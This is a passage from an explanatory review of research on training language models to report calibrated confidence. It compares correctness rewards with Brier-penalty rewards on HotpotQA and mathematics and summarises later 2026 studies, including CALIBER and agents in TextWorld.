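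| | Accuracy, trained kind | ECE, trained kind | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training on HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| **Training on mathematics** | | | | |
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
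| Reward for correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The correctness reward lowered calibration error on the kind of question used in training, where accuracy rose sharply, but raised it on other kinds. The model trained this way on HotpotQA was right only about 30% of the time on other datasets when its stated confidence was 80% to 90%. Adding the Brier penalty roughly halved calibration error on other datasets. For the model trained on HotpotQA, it also raised AUROC on those datasets from 0.50 to 0.68.

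The results after training on HotpotQA with the penalty fit the claim about novel tasks. The model was almost perfectly calibrated on that kind of question, but its error was seven times as large on the other sets. Much of that error was probably overconfidence, since the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the error was 0.23 on HotpotQA and only 0.17 on the other sets, so calibration isn't always worse outside the training data. The other sets, which include TriviaQA and GSM8K, were also new only to this stage of training and differed in difficulty.

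A single test of calibration can be misleading. The model trained only for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything, but it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it, like the other HotpotQA models, got about 90% of the questions right.

Asking that model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error on the other sets only from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.26 without this analysis, so the penalty lowered the error more than the analysis did.

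### Calibration rewards in 2026

Later tests by other researchers were less encouraging about transfer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) applied Damani and colleagues' reward to three model families. Compared with the untrained models, it reduced calibration error by 26.7% on HotpotQA but by only 2.4% on three other datasets, where AUROC also got worse. The study's own reward reduced the error on those datasets by 31.1%. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) also reports that its method transfers better than Damani and colleagues' reward. Each team was promoting its own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

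Calibration training can fail if the model rarely or never states low confidence before training begins, because reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces. A model that never states less than 80% can't learn that 30% would have earned a higher reward on a hard question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* addresses this by first training the model on examples that include low confidence after wrong answers. This improved the results of five reinforcement learning methods across 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming problems, stated confidence still clustered on a few values after calibration training, and right and wrong answers shared those values. Its alternative method derives confidence from the model's output probabilities.

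Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, is unusual because it trains a model's confidence before reasoning as well as after. Suppose a model solves a problem in 12 of 16 attempts. The target for its confidence before reasoning is 0.75 in every attempt, while the target afterwards is 1 for the 12 successes and 0 for the four failures. Using individual outcomes as the target for the first estimate would also average 0.75, but the signal would be noisier.

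After training on mathematics, CALIBER had the lowest calibration error and Brier score of the methods tested on GPQA and TriviaQA. The abstract doesn't specify whether these results refer to confidence before or after reasoning, so it's unclear whether the estimates made before reasoning carried over to these tasks. Reporting the two kinds of confidence separately on unfamiliar questions would show how much of any improvement depends on seeing the answer.

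Agents face a harder test, because they must judge a task before doing most of the work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes agents trained with a calibration reward in TextWorld, a collection of text-based games, and tested on games held out from training. The reward improved calibration during the games without lowering the success rate of about 20%, but it didn't help the agents choose between games. In the half of the games where they were most confident, untrained agents succeeded 36.2% of the time, and trained agents 34.9% to 36.2%.
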